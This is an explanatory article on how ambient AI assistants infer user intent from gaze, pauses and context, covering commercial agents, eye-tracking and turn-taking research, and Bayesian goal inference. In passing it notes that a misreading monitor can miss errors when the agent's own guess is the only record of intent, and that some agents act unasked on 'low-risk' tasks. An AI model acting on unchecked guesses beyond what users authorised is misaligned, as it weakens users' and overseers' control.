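# Aligning AI Assistants to Intent Inferred from Sensor Data

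## From answering requests to acting on observed behaviour

Ordinary chatbots and voice assistants wait for a question or a command. An ambient assistant is an AI system that observes a person continuously and may help without being asked. Its input is a sensor stream, a continuous record of activity on a device or of data from a camera, microphone, eye tracker, or motion or body sensor. The assistant infers from this stream what the person is trying to do and acts on the inference, perhaps by drafting a reply or naming the next step of a repair.

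Aligning an assistant means getting it to do what the person actually wants. This is difficult even when the person gives instructions, because people word them loosely, and an ambient assistant often has no instructions to follow.

### One task, done twice

Suppose a cyclist is changing the pads in a hydraulic disc brake for the first time. The old pads are on the bench. The cyclist asks a phone assistant what to do before fitting the new ones, and it answers that the pistons have to go back into the caliper, or the new pads won't fit.

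Now suppose the cyclist is wearing smart glasses with a camera and an eye tracker. The old pads are out, the cyclist's hands have stopped moving, and the cyclist has been looking at the caliper for six seconds. The assistant says the same sentence about the pistons without being asked.

That may be what the cyclist wanted to hear, but the six seconds have other equally plausible explanations. The cyclist may have taken the pads out only to clean them, may have spotted a film of fluid and be wondering where it came from, or may be distracted by someone talking in the next room and not really looking at anything. The sentence is mechanically correct in all of these cases, but the cyclist would welcome it in perhaps only one.

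The spoken question provided four things that the glasses could not record: the user's goal, when they wanted help, their permission to give it, and a text to check the answer against.

People seldom state their whole goal in a request. In *Hands-On with Computer History*, published by the Apple news site MacStories, a reviewer describes asking OpenAI's Codex and Apple's Siri to send a draft article to a colleague. Codex put the file in the message thread, as the reviewer had hoped, while Siri pasted in the whole text, including the formatting codes. The reviewer hadn't specified how to send the draft, so each assistant guessed. A request therefore reduces how much an assistant has to infer but doesn't eliminate it. Here the assistants had to guess only the format, whereas the glasses have to guess the whole task.

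People who ask for help have already decided that they can spare the attention at that moment. A cyclist holding a spring in place with two fingers, for example, would wait before asking.

A user who asks a question also authorises an answer, but usually not much else. Products that act without being asked rely on standing permission, which the user either grants once at setup or inherits from a default. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that since September 2026, the default settings have let ChatGPT use newly connected health data whenever it is relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen this. That is decent evidence of what most users like, but it doesn't show whether a particular user would have agreed on a particular occasion.

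The text of a request is useful afterwards for checking whether the assistant did the right thing. The same release notes describe safety monitoring in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, that looks for cases where an agent may have misread the user's instructions and can pause the conversation for review. Such a check needs an instruction to compare the agent's actions with. When the glasses speak unprompted, the only record of the user's goal is the assistant's own guess, so the check will tend to find no problem even if that guess was wrong.

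Some designs put the request back in. A beta feature that OpenAI added to Codex in October 2026 predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box. The user presses Tab to accept it, can edit it, and still has to send it. The guess becomes a sentence that the person has had a chance to read before adopting it, at the price of a keystroke or two. (People may of course accept a plausible sentence that they would never have thought of writing.)

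Requiring a request every time also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that a chatbot which only answers is limited by what its users know to ask for. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler similarly argues that many people, faced with a blank page and an assistant that can do almost anything, ask for nothing. His *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) presents unprompted nudges as the solution, but warns that too many will drive people to switch the service off. The cyclist example supports both arguments, since someone who has never heard of brake pistons can't ask about them.

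### Intent, preference, attention and need

"What the person wants" covers several different things, and an assistant can be right about one and wrong about another.

Intent is what a person is trying to bring about now. The cyclist intends to fit new brake pads this afternoon. A preference lasts longer. The cyclist likes to work repairs out alone and dislikes being talked through them. Attention is what the person is looking at or thinking about at the moment, such as a scratch in the paint, and it may have no bearing on what they are doing. A need is something a person lacks that their goals or welfare require, whether or not they know it. If brake fluid has got onto the new pads, the cyclist needs to know that they will no longer grip properly, but has no intent about this because the thought hasn't come up.

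These differences arise in real products. OpenAI warns that Pulse, its daily briefing, may offer tips for a project the user has already finished. In such a case the chat history reflects what the user intended last month rather than what they intend today. Acting on need raises a different problem. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, about the company's always-on agents, promises, among other uses, that they will spot that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request once the user approves. The buyer wasn't trying to get money back, so an assistant that strictly served intent would keep quiet, even though most buyers would want to be told. But the further an assistant moves from what people are trying to do towards what would be good for them, the more it relies on its own judgment of what is good for them.

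Researchers who infer wants from behaviour distinguish between a reward function and a policy. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. For the cyclist, working brakes would score high, a lost afternoon low, and an unwanted voice in the ear below zero. A policy specifies what someone does in each situation, for instance "when a part doesn't fit, stop and look at it, and after a minute ask". Cameras and logs capture behaviour, which is evidence about the policy, but researchers have to infer the reward function.

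Inferring what people want from what they do requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the two are linked. The cyclist's six seconds of stillness mean a wish for help if people go still when they are stuck, but a wish for quiet if people go still when they are examining something. Nothing in the footage shows which assumption is right. Every ambient assistant relies on some behaviour model, even one that runs on a large language model and has no explicit reward function. In that case, the assumption is part of what the language model learned in training, which makes it hard to inspect.

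### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Researchers have long tried to infer what computer users want from what they do. In 1998, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research described the Lumière project, whose prototype monitored people working in Excel. It looked for signs that a user might need help, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, or opening and closing a dialogue box without doing anything in it. From these signs, it used a Bayesian network (a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached) to estimate which kind of help the user needed. It separately estimated how likely the user was to want any help at that moment, and Horvitz later built this consideration into a rule for deciding when to act.

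The team had begun by having human experts play the assistant, watching users' screens from another room and typing advice. When the advice missed a user's real goal, the user often got distracted and started trying out the features it described, which made the experts think they had guessed right. An assistant that counted followed advice as success would have made the same mistake.

The public version was the Office Assistant in Office 97, the animated paperclip that people came to call Clippy. Microsoft kept Bayesian models for finding help topics, but it left out Lumière's lasting profile of each user and used a separate, simpler set of rules to produce unrequested tips. It switched the Assistant off by default in Office XP and removed it from Office 2007. Clippy's bad reputation has lasted. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), a report on Pulse, mentioned Clippy and cautioned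 that not everyone will want a proactive chatbot. But Clippy is weaker evidence against inferring needs from behaviour than it seems, because the tips that annoyed people owed little to Lumière's method of inference.

### What current products read

Lumière tracked events inside one program, while the products of 2025 and 2026 track users' activity across accounts and applications. These products differ a good deal in how much they rely on inference.

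OpenAI released Pulse as a preview in September 2025. Overnight, it goes through the user's chat history, direct feedback and ChatGPT's memory (details kept from earlier conversations), and the next day it presents a set of short updates. Gmail and Google Calendar are optional extra sources, off by default. OpenAI tried Pulse with college students before the release and reports that many of them began to find it useful once they started telling it what they wanted to see. This is an informal finding from a company about its own product, but it is telling because Pulse was supposed to appeal to users by not requiring them to ask.

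ChatGPT's Computer History, released in August 2026 for Mac computers, records much more but does less with it unasked. According to 9to5Mac, it logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. OpenAI states that it takes no screenshots, records no sound, leaves out private browsing and stays off until the user turns it on. Users choose which apps and websites to include, and can inspect or delete entries. ChatGPT mostly uses the record to answer later requests, such as finding yesterday's planning document. OpenAI's guide, *Using your computer and browser*, describes it alongside Appshots, a feature that shares the window in front when the user presses two keys. Taking an Appshot is somewhat like making a request, because the user deliberately picks out a window at that moment, whereas Computer History has to infer afterwards which of the day's windows mattered.

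The MacStories reviewer published part of one entry, which shows how the software turns activity into a description of a person. The software writes a summary every ten minutes, and this one ran to nearly 700 words. It recorded that the user had continued writing an article, consulted some documentation and briefly exchanged messages with a colleague, whom it named. Parts of it were carefully worded. For example, it recorded that the user had queued a screenshot for upload but that the software had observed no completed upload. It also described a visit to the settings page as "likely related" to the article. This is an inference about purpose, stored in the same file as the observations, and a later prompt may draw on both. MacStories adds that the app deletes the raw event files after 48 hours, so the written summary can outlast the evidence behind it.

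Meta's Muse, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, starts from something closer to a request. A person shares a goal, and Muse helps to make a plan and then "advances the work on its own", according to Meta's description, quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). It also suggests ideas unprompted, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user. Muse can use email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart home data from apps the user chooses to connect, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* notes that Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but it carries out tasks considered "low-risk" without sign-off.

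OpenAI followed with dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reports that here too the user provides a goal and sets limits on what the agent may do alone. Dots differ in what they do between conversations. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's launch page on "proactive research", in which a dot uses read-only tools to look through the user's connected apps in the background for ways to help. Since late October, dots have also been able to text some users first.

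On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and to Europe. The reporter Sabrina Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about agents, set one up on a whim. She writes in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) that notifications began to arrive without any further input and "honestly amazed" her. Siegler is similarly pleased with both Muse and dots. These are the impressions of two people who follow technology for a living, and neither reports how many suggestions missed.

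Two hardware products extend sensing beyond accounts and screens. Bee, a wearable from a start-up that Amazon bought in 2025, listens to the conversations around its wearer and turns them into summaries and reminders. OpenAI is reportedly working on a screenless smart speaker that would combine ChatGPT with "advanced sensors" and a proactive assistant (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI's first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker*). It is unclear which sensors the speaker would use and what the assistant would infer from them.

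The glasses in the bicycle workshop are still some way ahead of current products. Most products use data from accounts and screens, a few use audio, and systems that infer intent from gaze or bodily signals are mainly found in research. Products that use accounts and screens also tend to start from a goal the user has typed in, which leaves less to guess, but the underlying process is the same.

### From signal to correction

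In one of OpenAI's launch examples, which Reynar also quotes, an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

The signal was something in his connected apps that suggested he had finished work without billing for it. From this, the dot inferred that he wanted to be paid. It then had to decide whether to stay silent, mention the unbilled work, draft the invoice or send it. It drafted the invoice and asked before sending it, and he approved. A developer could treat that approval as a sign that the guess was right and train later versions on it, along with vaguer reactions from other people, such as swiping away a notification.

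The remaining part is correction, which this tester didn't need. Suppose he had written the piece for free, as a favour to the editor. He could have refused the invoice, but the dot would have learned only that he didn't want it sent, not why. To correct the inference, he would need to find out that the dot had assumed the piece was paid work, and have a way to tell it otherwise.

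## What gaze, pauses and context reveal about intent

An eye tracker records a stream of eye positions, with gaps where the cyclist blinked or the tracker couldn't detect the pupil. Software can make mistakes when it turns this stream into an event, such as a six-second look at the caliper. Mistakes are also possible in the next step, which infers a state of mind from the event, such as being stuck.

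### From eye positions to looks

People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of the retina, about one degree wide, so they must point their eyes at whatever they want to examine. The eyes move in sudden jumps called saccades, separated by rests called fixations. *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (Jacob, 1991) gives the usual length of a fixation as 200 to 600 milliseconds. The eyes tremble slightly even during a fixation, though people feel that they are looking steadily at one thing.

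Jacob wanted to use eye movements as live input to a computer. He first tried averaging the positions, which removed the eye's tremble but also turned its jumps into slow glides that the user had never made. He then wrote a rule based on how eyes are known to move. If the measured position stayed within about half a degree for 100 milliseconds, the software reported a fixation. The fixation continued while the positions stayed within about one degree, and ended once they had been farther away for 50 milliseconds. Gaps of up to 200 milliseconds counted as blinks. In three seconds of very jumpy data, the rule found about six fixations, which was much closer to what the user thought he had been doing.

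Other researchers set very different thresholds. To identify moments of real attention in first-person videos, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) required a fixation to last at least two seconds in *STREAMGAZE*. They found about 18 fixations per video with this threshold, compared with 93 at one second and 5 at three seconds. Two assistants using different thresholds could therefore reach different conclusions from the same eye-tracking data about whether the cyclist had looked at the caliper.

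### The Midas touch

When gaze replaces the mouse, so that looking at something selects it, users set off a command wherever they look. Jacob found selecting by gaze exciting at first but soon unbearable for this reason. In 1990 he named this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. People look at things to see them, and they don't expect a look to have consequences. Jacob concluded that software can't in general tell whether a user wants a look to do something or is just looking around.

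The usual way to prevent accidental selections by gaze is to require a dwell time. The computer acts only after a look clearly longer than an ordinary fixation, often 700 milliseconds to a second. Most people find this uncomfortable, but it prevents most accidental selections because users know the rule and can stare on purpose.

The wearer of an ambient assistant hasn't agreed to any such rule. A longer threshold filters out glances, but it can't distinguish between the possible reasons for a long look like the cyclist's. The result is a milder form of the Midas touch, in which the assistant explains whatever the person looks at for long enough.

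### From camera frame to spoken help

Reading is a good setting for using gaze because readers look at particular words and researchers can test afterwards what they took in. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses smart glasses to follow a person's reading, then talks to them about the parts they seemed to find hard.

The glasses have one camera facing forwards and two facing the eyes. Software works out where the wearer is looking and marks that point on the forward view with a translucent red dot. Every half second, the system sends this picture and a close-up of the area around the dot to the language model GPT-4.1. The model returns a short entry naming the word or object under the dot and its surroundings, for example "Quantum" and the sentence it appears in. These entries form a list with timestamps.

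After the reader finishes the passage, GPT-4.1 receives the whole list along with the text. It is prompted to identify repeated looks at the same sentence, returns to earlier sentences, stares away from the text and skipped sentences, and then any struggles that might require help. In one analysis of a passage about superdeterminism, an idea in quantum physics, the model counted six looks at that word and two glances at the edge of the monitor. A voice assistant then starts a conversation about the most likely difficulty. It is instructed to use words like "might" and "seems", and to check with the reader before moving on.

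This list is much coarser than Jacob's data. At two pictures a second, the system can miss an ordinary fixation, and "fixations" in the prompt means repeated looks at a sentence over several seconds. Most of the inference therefore depends on the language model's assumptions about how stuck readers behave. Those assumptions are the system's behaviour model, and only a few lines of the prompt cover them.

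Danry and colleagues tested the assistant on 36 people. Each person read one passage with it and another with an assistant that had no gaze data. The second assistant was a strong baseline because it had the text and a language model's prediction of what readers would struggle with. People recalled 96.3% of the facts tested after talking to the gaze-aware assistant, against 88.9% with the other one. The test covered three facts per passage, so the difference was 104 facts against 96, out of 108. The gain was statistically significant but small, and scores were so high in both conditions that the test may have hidden a larger difference. People also did slightly better on defining terms (83.3% against 77.8%) and on questions about the underlying concepts (51.9% against 49.1%), but neither gain was significant.

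The participants also rated the accuracy of the written analyses behind the conversations, giving the gaze-based analysis 5.5 out of 7 and the text-only one 4.3. When they saw both kinds side by side for a third passage, 23 of the 36 participants (63.9%) preferred the gaze-based one. If neither kind were actually preferred, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the accuracy ratings are better evidence than the preference. But the difference in ratings disappeared on the harder passages, perhaps because both analyses flagged the same difficult ideas.

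These ratings may also overstate how often the inferences were right. One participant had wondered whether the system was listing things at random, but trusted it because it was more specific than the other system. An analysis that cites counts and timestamps will sound specific even when its conclusion is wrong.

Five participants said the system mistook rereading for difficulty when they were confirming a point or connecting ideas. One said the passages it flagged were sometimes the ones they had understood best. Another had skimmed a part because they already knew the topic, and the system inferred that they needed more help with it. A third was going back and forth between terms to work out how they were related, but the system inferred that they wanted a definition of each. One reader's real difficulty was understanding how tectonic plates relate to the layer beneath them, and the reader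 doubted that eye tracking could ever detect this. Danry and colleagues suspect that their prompt added to the problem by telling the model to search for needs.

In early pilot sessions, the assistant spoke while people were still reading. It often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated them, even when it was right about what they found hard, so in the main study it waited until the end of each passage. The results therefore apply to help given after a passage. An assistant that has correctly guessed a difficulty still has to decide whether to mention it right away.

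The experiment also assumed that the wearer was reading. Glasses that people wear all day would have to detect this first, which is a research problem in itself. In *Reading Recognition in the Wild*, Yang, Alam and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by collecting 100 hours of video of people reading and doing other things.

### Whether models use gaze at all

A model given gaze data may not use it. Lee and colleagues examined this with StreamGaze, a set of 8,521 questions about 285 first-person videos of cooking, laboratory work and assembly. A green dot in each frame shows where the person is looking, and a red circle marks the area around it. For some questions, the model must identify which object the person looked at next, or which visible object they never looked at. For others, it must predict what the person will do next, or raise an alert when a certain object comes into view.

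People scored 82.7% overall, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 59.8%. The gap was wider on predicting the person's next action, the task closest to inferring intent. People got 84% of these questions right, and no model got more than 44%.

Lee and colleagues then compared one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL, with and without gaze. They presented gaze in several ways, following *In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that treats gaze as an important indicator of intent. The model scored 44.6% without gaze data. Either describing the gaze in text or drawing the dot and circle lowered the score to 42.9%, while a map of where the person had been looking raised it to 45.4%. The model was probably answering almost entirely from the scene.

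A test of one small model isn't conclusive, and stronger models have come out since. The result also doesn't contradict the reading experiment. There, GPT-4.1 first turned the red dot into a list of words, so the later inference worked on text, which language models handle well. But the result does mean that including an eye tracker in a product doesn't guarantee that gaze informs its guesses. Developers can check by removing the gaze data and seeing whether the guesses get worse.

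### When a silence means that someone has finished

Pauses are easier to measure than gaze, since they require only a microphone and a voice activity detector, which is software that separates speech from silence. Even so, voice assistants have trouble telling whether a speaker who pauses has finished. *FireRedChat* (2025) points out that speakers give no signal equivalent to pressing "send" on a typed message.

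The simplest way for an assistant to decide that a user has finished speaking is a timeout, where it answers once the silence has lasted a set time. Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, report that this is still a widely used default. *Everything Counts* (2025) reports that OpenAI's developer tools include a setting for the length of the silence, and infers that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode relied on pauses too. Users had complained that it interrupted them when they paused briefly.

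No timeout suits everyone, because pauses within a turn are often longer than the gaps between speakers. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz et al., 2026) examined 1,211 silences in Turkish video calls. The speaker had finished in 578 of them and went on talking in the other 633, usually after about half a second. An assistant would have to wait 1.38 seconds every time to interrupt no more than 10% of these mid-turn pauses, whereas people in conversation usually reply within a few hundred milliseconds.

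Newer systems also use the user's words. In *TASTE2* (2026), after 100 milliseconds of silence, a language model estimates the probability that the turn is over from what the user has said so far. If the probability is above 30%, the assistant starts talking.

People often pause after a complete clause and then carry on. "Book a table for Friday" sounds complete, but the speaker may add "or Saturday, if they're full". Given one real ending and one mid-turn pause, the best text model that Bayrak and colleagues tested identified the real ending about 64% of the time. A commercial detector was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple timing measures, such as how long the person had been speaking, were about as informative as the words. Adding the text model to a timeout saved only about a tenth of a second at the same rate of interruptions.

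How well a detector handles pauses also depends on the speech it was trained on. Sharon and colleagues trained the same detector once on telephone calls between people and once on single complete requests to machines, then tested both versions on customer service calls. The version trained on requests responded too early in 71.5% of cases, compared with 19.1% for the version trained on conversations. The researchers tuned the thresholds to the test, which makes both versions look better than they are, but the difference is large. People hesitate less when they give a machine a single command, so the requests contained fewer pauses after which the speaker continued.

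Detecting the end of a turn is still much easier than explaining a silence. The speaker has either finished or not, and the next few seconds usually show which, so researchers can label pauses in recordings without asking the speakers. The cyclist's silence is harder to interpret because it may mean thought, doubt, completion or distraction. What happens next doesn't settle the question, because the cyclist will eventually pick up a spanner whether they were thinking or stuck. Lumière gave a sudden pause about the right weight by treating it as only one sign among several.

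### What place, objects, sound and history add

Context can rule out some of these explanations. A person standing still in a kitchen with an empty packet is more likely to want a shopping list than one standing still at a bus stop. A camera can show an assistant the place and the objects, a microphone can pick up nearby speech, and a calendar or earlier recordings can provide information about plans and habits. Combining these clues is partly a matter of probability theory, but researchers can measure how much each one helps.

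*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents WAGIBench, a test of how well AI can infer what a person wearing camera glasses wants. The researchers, from Meta, had 348 people wear the glasses and act out short scripts, which produced 3,477 usable recordings. In one script, a person puts something in the recycling bin and has another item in front of them. The correct answer is that they want to look up whether the second item can be recycled.

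The correct answer for each recording comes from its script. Three raters checked that each recording followed its script, but the wearers weren't reporting their own goals. A model's answer therefore counts as correct when it matches a scriptwriter's idea of what someone in that scene would want. The scriptwriters started from popular phone apps, so every goal is something an app can do, and about two thirds are searches.

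In a multiple-choice test with four similar options, people watching the recordings picked the scripted goal 93% of the time, and the best model picked it 84% of the time. When the models had to come up with the goal themselves, the best one, GPT-4.1, produced a relevant goal only about 55% of the time. Another language model judged relevance and gave half marks for borderline answers. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Veerabadran and colleagues put this figure at about 57%, and at about 49% for the best of the smaller models, which are better suited to running on wearable devices.

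Some of the answers marked wrong were sensible. In one recording, a person draws a vase and, according to the script, wants to search for pictures of vases and flowers. The human raters all chose drawing tutorials, so the test marked them all wrong. In another recording, a person picks up a shirt and examines it, and the raters were split between looking up how to wash it by hand and adding laundry to a to-do list. When people compared two guesses about the same video, they agreed only about 75% of the time on which was more relevant or that neither was. Better models won't remove this kind of disagreement, because a scene like these fits several goals.

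Veerabadran and colleagues compared video alone with video plus one other signal, using recordings whose scripts made that signal relevant. The gains reached 35% on multiple choice and 30% when models wrote their own answers. Sound was more useful than digital data or history. In one recording, a person reads through a list of tasks, reaches "file taxes" and says they aren't sure how to do it. A model that had only the video suggested a playlist of relaxing music, but it got the goal right when it also had the transcript.

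But that person had come very close to asking for help. In another recording, a companion tells an injured person that they should look for a chiropractor online and make an appointment. So part of what sound added was a request, spoken to nobody in particular or to another person. People repairing a bicycle alone don't always describe their problems aloud, so an assistant in the workshop would often have less evidence of what they want.

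A language model invented the digital data to suit each scene, covering apps such as calendars, messages and maps. The data helped in some cases. One model guessed the wrong film from the video but the right one when also given the person's calendar and viewing history. Most of the data was irrelevant to the moment, though, and supplying only the relevant entries improved results by up to a further 12%. Real assistants can't rely on this filtering, because knowing which calendar entry matters already requires a good idea of what the person is doing.

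History came from the same person's earlier recordings. One person getting ready for bed had previously asked for white noise at bedtime. From the video alone, the model suggested looking up lamp designs, but with the history it suggested a relaxation exercise, which the judge accepted. Removing irrelevant history improved results by at most 5.6%. Extra context didn't always outweigh what was in view. One person had a university application due within days, but the model kept suggesting Christmas decoration ideas because there was a tree in the background, even when the researchers gave it only the relevant calendar entry.

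These scores all rest on the assumption that the wearer has already called on the assistant. WAGIBench doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a person wants nothing, and Veerabadran and colleagues say that a proactive assistant would need a new dataset with more such examples. People go through much of the day without wanting anything from an assistant, so one that spoke up on its own would probably be relevant less than 55% of the time.

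### People who can't easily ask

Adults who dislike having an assistant guess what they want can go back to typing questions, but young children often can't put into words what they are curious about and may not know what help is available. In *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children Exploring Picture Books*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called Ollie that tells children stories about detailed pictures on a screen and uses their gaze to choose what to talk about.

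Every half second, Ollie measures how strongly the child's gaze is concentrated on one of the 12 to 15 areas in the picture. A statistical model estimates whether the child is attending to that area or just looking around. If the child is attending, Ollie highlights the area, tells a short story about it, and links it to a related area it hasn't talked about yet.

The researchers also compared this method with a dwell rule that waits for a three-second look. They used recordings in which two experts from the team agreed on when children were attending to something. The dwell rule was right 99% of the time when it fired but caught only 26% of those moments. Ollie's method was right 79% of the time and caught 77%. A strict rule avoids false alarms mainly by firing less often. The recordings can show whether a child was attending, but not whether the child wanted a story.

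In the main study, 22 children aged five to eight used Ollie with and without gaze. The version without gaze spoke at fixed intervals about areas chosen at random. Once the story began, children looked at the area it described for an average of 6.5 seconds with the gaze version and 1.7 seconds with the other. They also looked at the second area more often with the gaze version, in 54% of cases compared with 35%. Fifteen children preferred the gaze version and four preferred the other, and 15 of the 16 parents interviewed chose the gaze version. But random choice is a weak baseline, and the researchers had told the children in advance that one version would use their gaze.

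Ollie's task is also easier than that of the glasses in the workshop, because Ollie only has to identify what a child is attending to, not what the child is trying to achieve. A story about a fire engine is suitable whether the child is curious about the engine, puzzled by it or just looking at it, whereas the advice about brake pistons fits only one of several explanations for the cyclist's look. An assistant needs less certainty about intent if its help is useful under most of the likely explanations.

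The Midas touch problem appeared slightly even here. Once children know that their gaze controls the story, they can't look around without affecting it. Some children who preferred the random version liked its surprises, or liked not having to keep looking at one part of the picture.

It is also hard to find out from children whether the assistant guessed well. Half of them couldn't give a specific reason for wanting or not wanting Ollie with them when they looked at pictures, so the people for whom inference is most useful may also be the least able to explain what it got wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that long fixations can accompany heavy mental effort, so the steady look that prompts Ollie to speak may come just when a child is working something out.

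## How a goal is inferred from behaviour

A pause or a long look usually fits several goals, so an assistant needs a way to choose between them. People do this all the time without noticing. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. An onlooker might conclude that she has changed her mind about where she is going, or that she has just posted a letter and is rushing to her next errand.

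Baker and colleagues call this reasoning inverse planning. It infers a goal from what someone did, whereas planning works out what to do to reach a goal. The observer lists the goals the person might have, predicts how a fairly sensible person would act under each one, and compares the predictions with what happened. The observer then assigns more probability to goals that predicted the behaviour well and less to those that predicted it badly.

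### Three explanations for a pause

The comparison uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person did anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in this situation. The observer multiplies the two terms for each goal, then divides each result by their total so that the final values add up to one. Each final value is that goal's posterior, its probability after the observer has seen the evidence.

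Suppose someone wearing smart glasses is making coffee with a new machine. They stop for four seconds and look at the water tank. They may want the next instruction, be checking that they filled the tank properly, or be distracted. Then they reach back to the tank.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the pause | After the pause | Likelihood of reaching back | After reaching back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
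| Wants the next instruction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Checking the work | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Distracted | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

For the pause, the multiplication gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.02, which add up to 0.35. Dividing each product by 0.35 gives the fourth column. Those figures are the priors for the next step, and the same arithmetic gives the last column.

Checking was the most probable explanation at the start. After the pause, wanting an instruction became slightly more probable, because in this example people who want one are twice as likely to pause as people who are checking. A second later, checking was again more probable than wanting an instruction. An assistant that spoke during the pause would have been acting on nearly even odds, and whether that is good enough depends on how bad a wrong interruption would be.

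Distraction isn't a goal, but it has to be on the list of explanations. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations listed, so without distraction the other two would share all of it, however badly they both fitted the behaviour.

### Where the likelihoods come from

A developer could estimate the likelihoods by recording many people making coffee, asking them what they were doing, and counting. This is slow, and the counts wouldn't transfer to a different machine or to a bicycle repair. Baker and colleagues instead derive the likelihoods from a general principle, that people tend to choose efficient ways of getting what they want. The usual mathematical form of this principle is Boltzmann rationality:

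P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β · Q(state, action, goal))

The state is the situation the person is in, such as standing at the machine with the tank half full. Q is the value of taking an action in that state, given the goal, which is everything the person can expect to gain or lose by taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so equal increases in value produce larger and larger increases in the result. As before, dividing each result by the total over all available actions turns the results into probabilities.

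The parameter β represents how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose someone is checking the tank, and reaching back to it has a value of 2 while moving on to the filter has a value of 1. With β at 0, the two actions are equally likely. With β at 1, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to reach back, and with β at 3, about 20 times as likely. The observer therefore treats a single odd movement as strong evidence against a goal when β is high and as noise when β is low.

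To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a small circle moving through a maze with a wall and three possible destinations, marked A, B and C. They told the volunteers that the circle was an alien heading for one of these destinations, stopped the animation partway, and asked how likely each destination was. In the model, every step carries a penalty until the alien arrives, so a sensible alien takes the shortest path.

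The volunteers' ratings closely matched the model's. While the circle's path was still the shortest way to both A and B, people rated the two about equally. Once the circle had passed the wall and taken a step towards one of them, people became much more certain of its goal.

The researchers also compared different assumptions about goals. If a person has one fixed goal, only erratic behaviour, meaning a low β, can explain the woman's U-turn. A second version of the model allows goals to change along the way, and a third allows for an errand before the final destination. The version with changing goals, with a 25% chance of a change after each move, fitted the volunteers' judgments best in this experiment. An assistant also needs to allow for changing goals, or it will keep helping with a task that its user has dropped.

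The experiment provides good evidence about how people interpret a moving circle with three labelled destinations, but it doesn't test whether such interpretations are correct for real people, whose possible goals aren't labelled. The model also assumes that the alien knows the whole maze, whereas someone making coffee may not have noticed that the tank is empty.

An observer learns little from a pause in the maze model. Staying still is penalised as much as a step and brings the alien no closer to any letter, so it is a similarly small mistake whatever the goal is. The general principle of efficiency doesn't explain why people stop, so a developer would have to add an explanation, such as a value for looking or thinking, to get likelihoods as different as 0.6 and 0.3 for the coffee drinker's pause.

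### From a list of goals to a reward function

Someone who wants coffee may also want to get it quickly, without spilling anything, and without an assistant talking in their ear. A reward function can include these preferences, unlike a list of goals, because it gives every outcome a number. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well.

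Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the set of all reward functions that would make it so. This set is always large. It includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, because all behaviour is then equally good. Later methods therefore needed a way to choose one function from the set.

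One way to infer a whole reward function, rather than a goal, is to apply Bayes' rule again. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to estimate how probable each possible reward function was. The principle is much the same as in Baker's mazes, but there are infinitely many reward functions, so programs have to approximate these probabilities.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose differently and tried their method on real behaviour. They used location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of motorway or the number of hard left turns. The reward for a route is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, and the method has to find the weights:

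P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f)

Here f is the list of feature totals for the route and θ is the list of weights. Many patterns of driving would match the average features in the data. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. This gives the formula above, under which equally good routes are equally likely and better routes are exponentially more likely.

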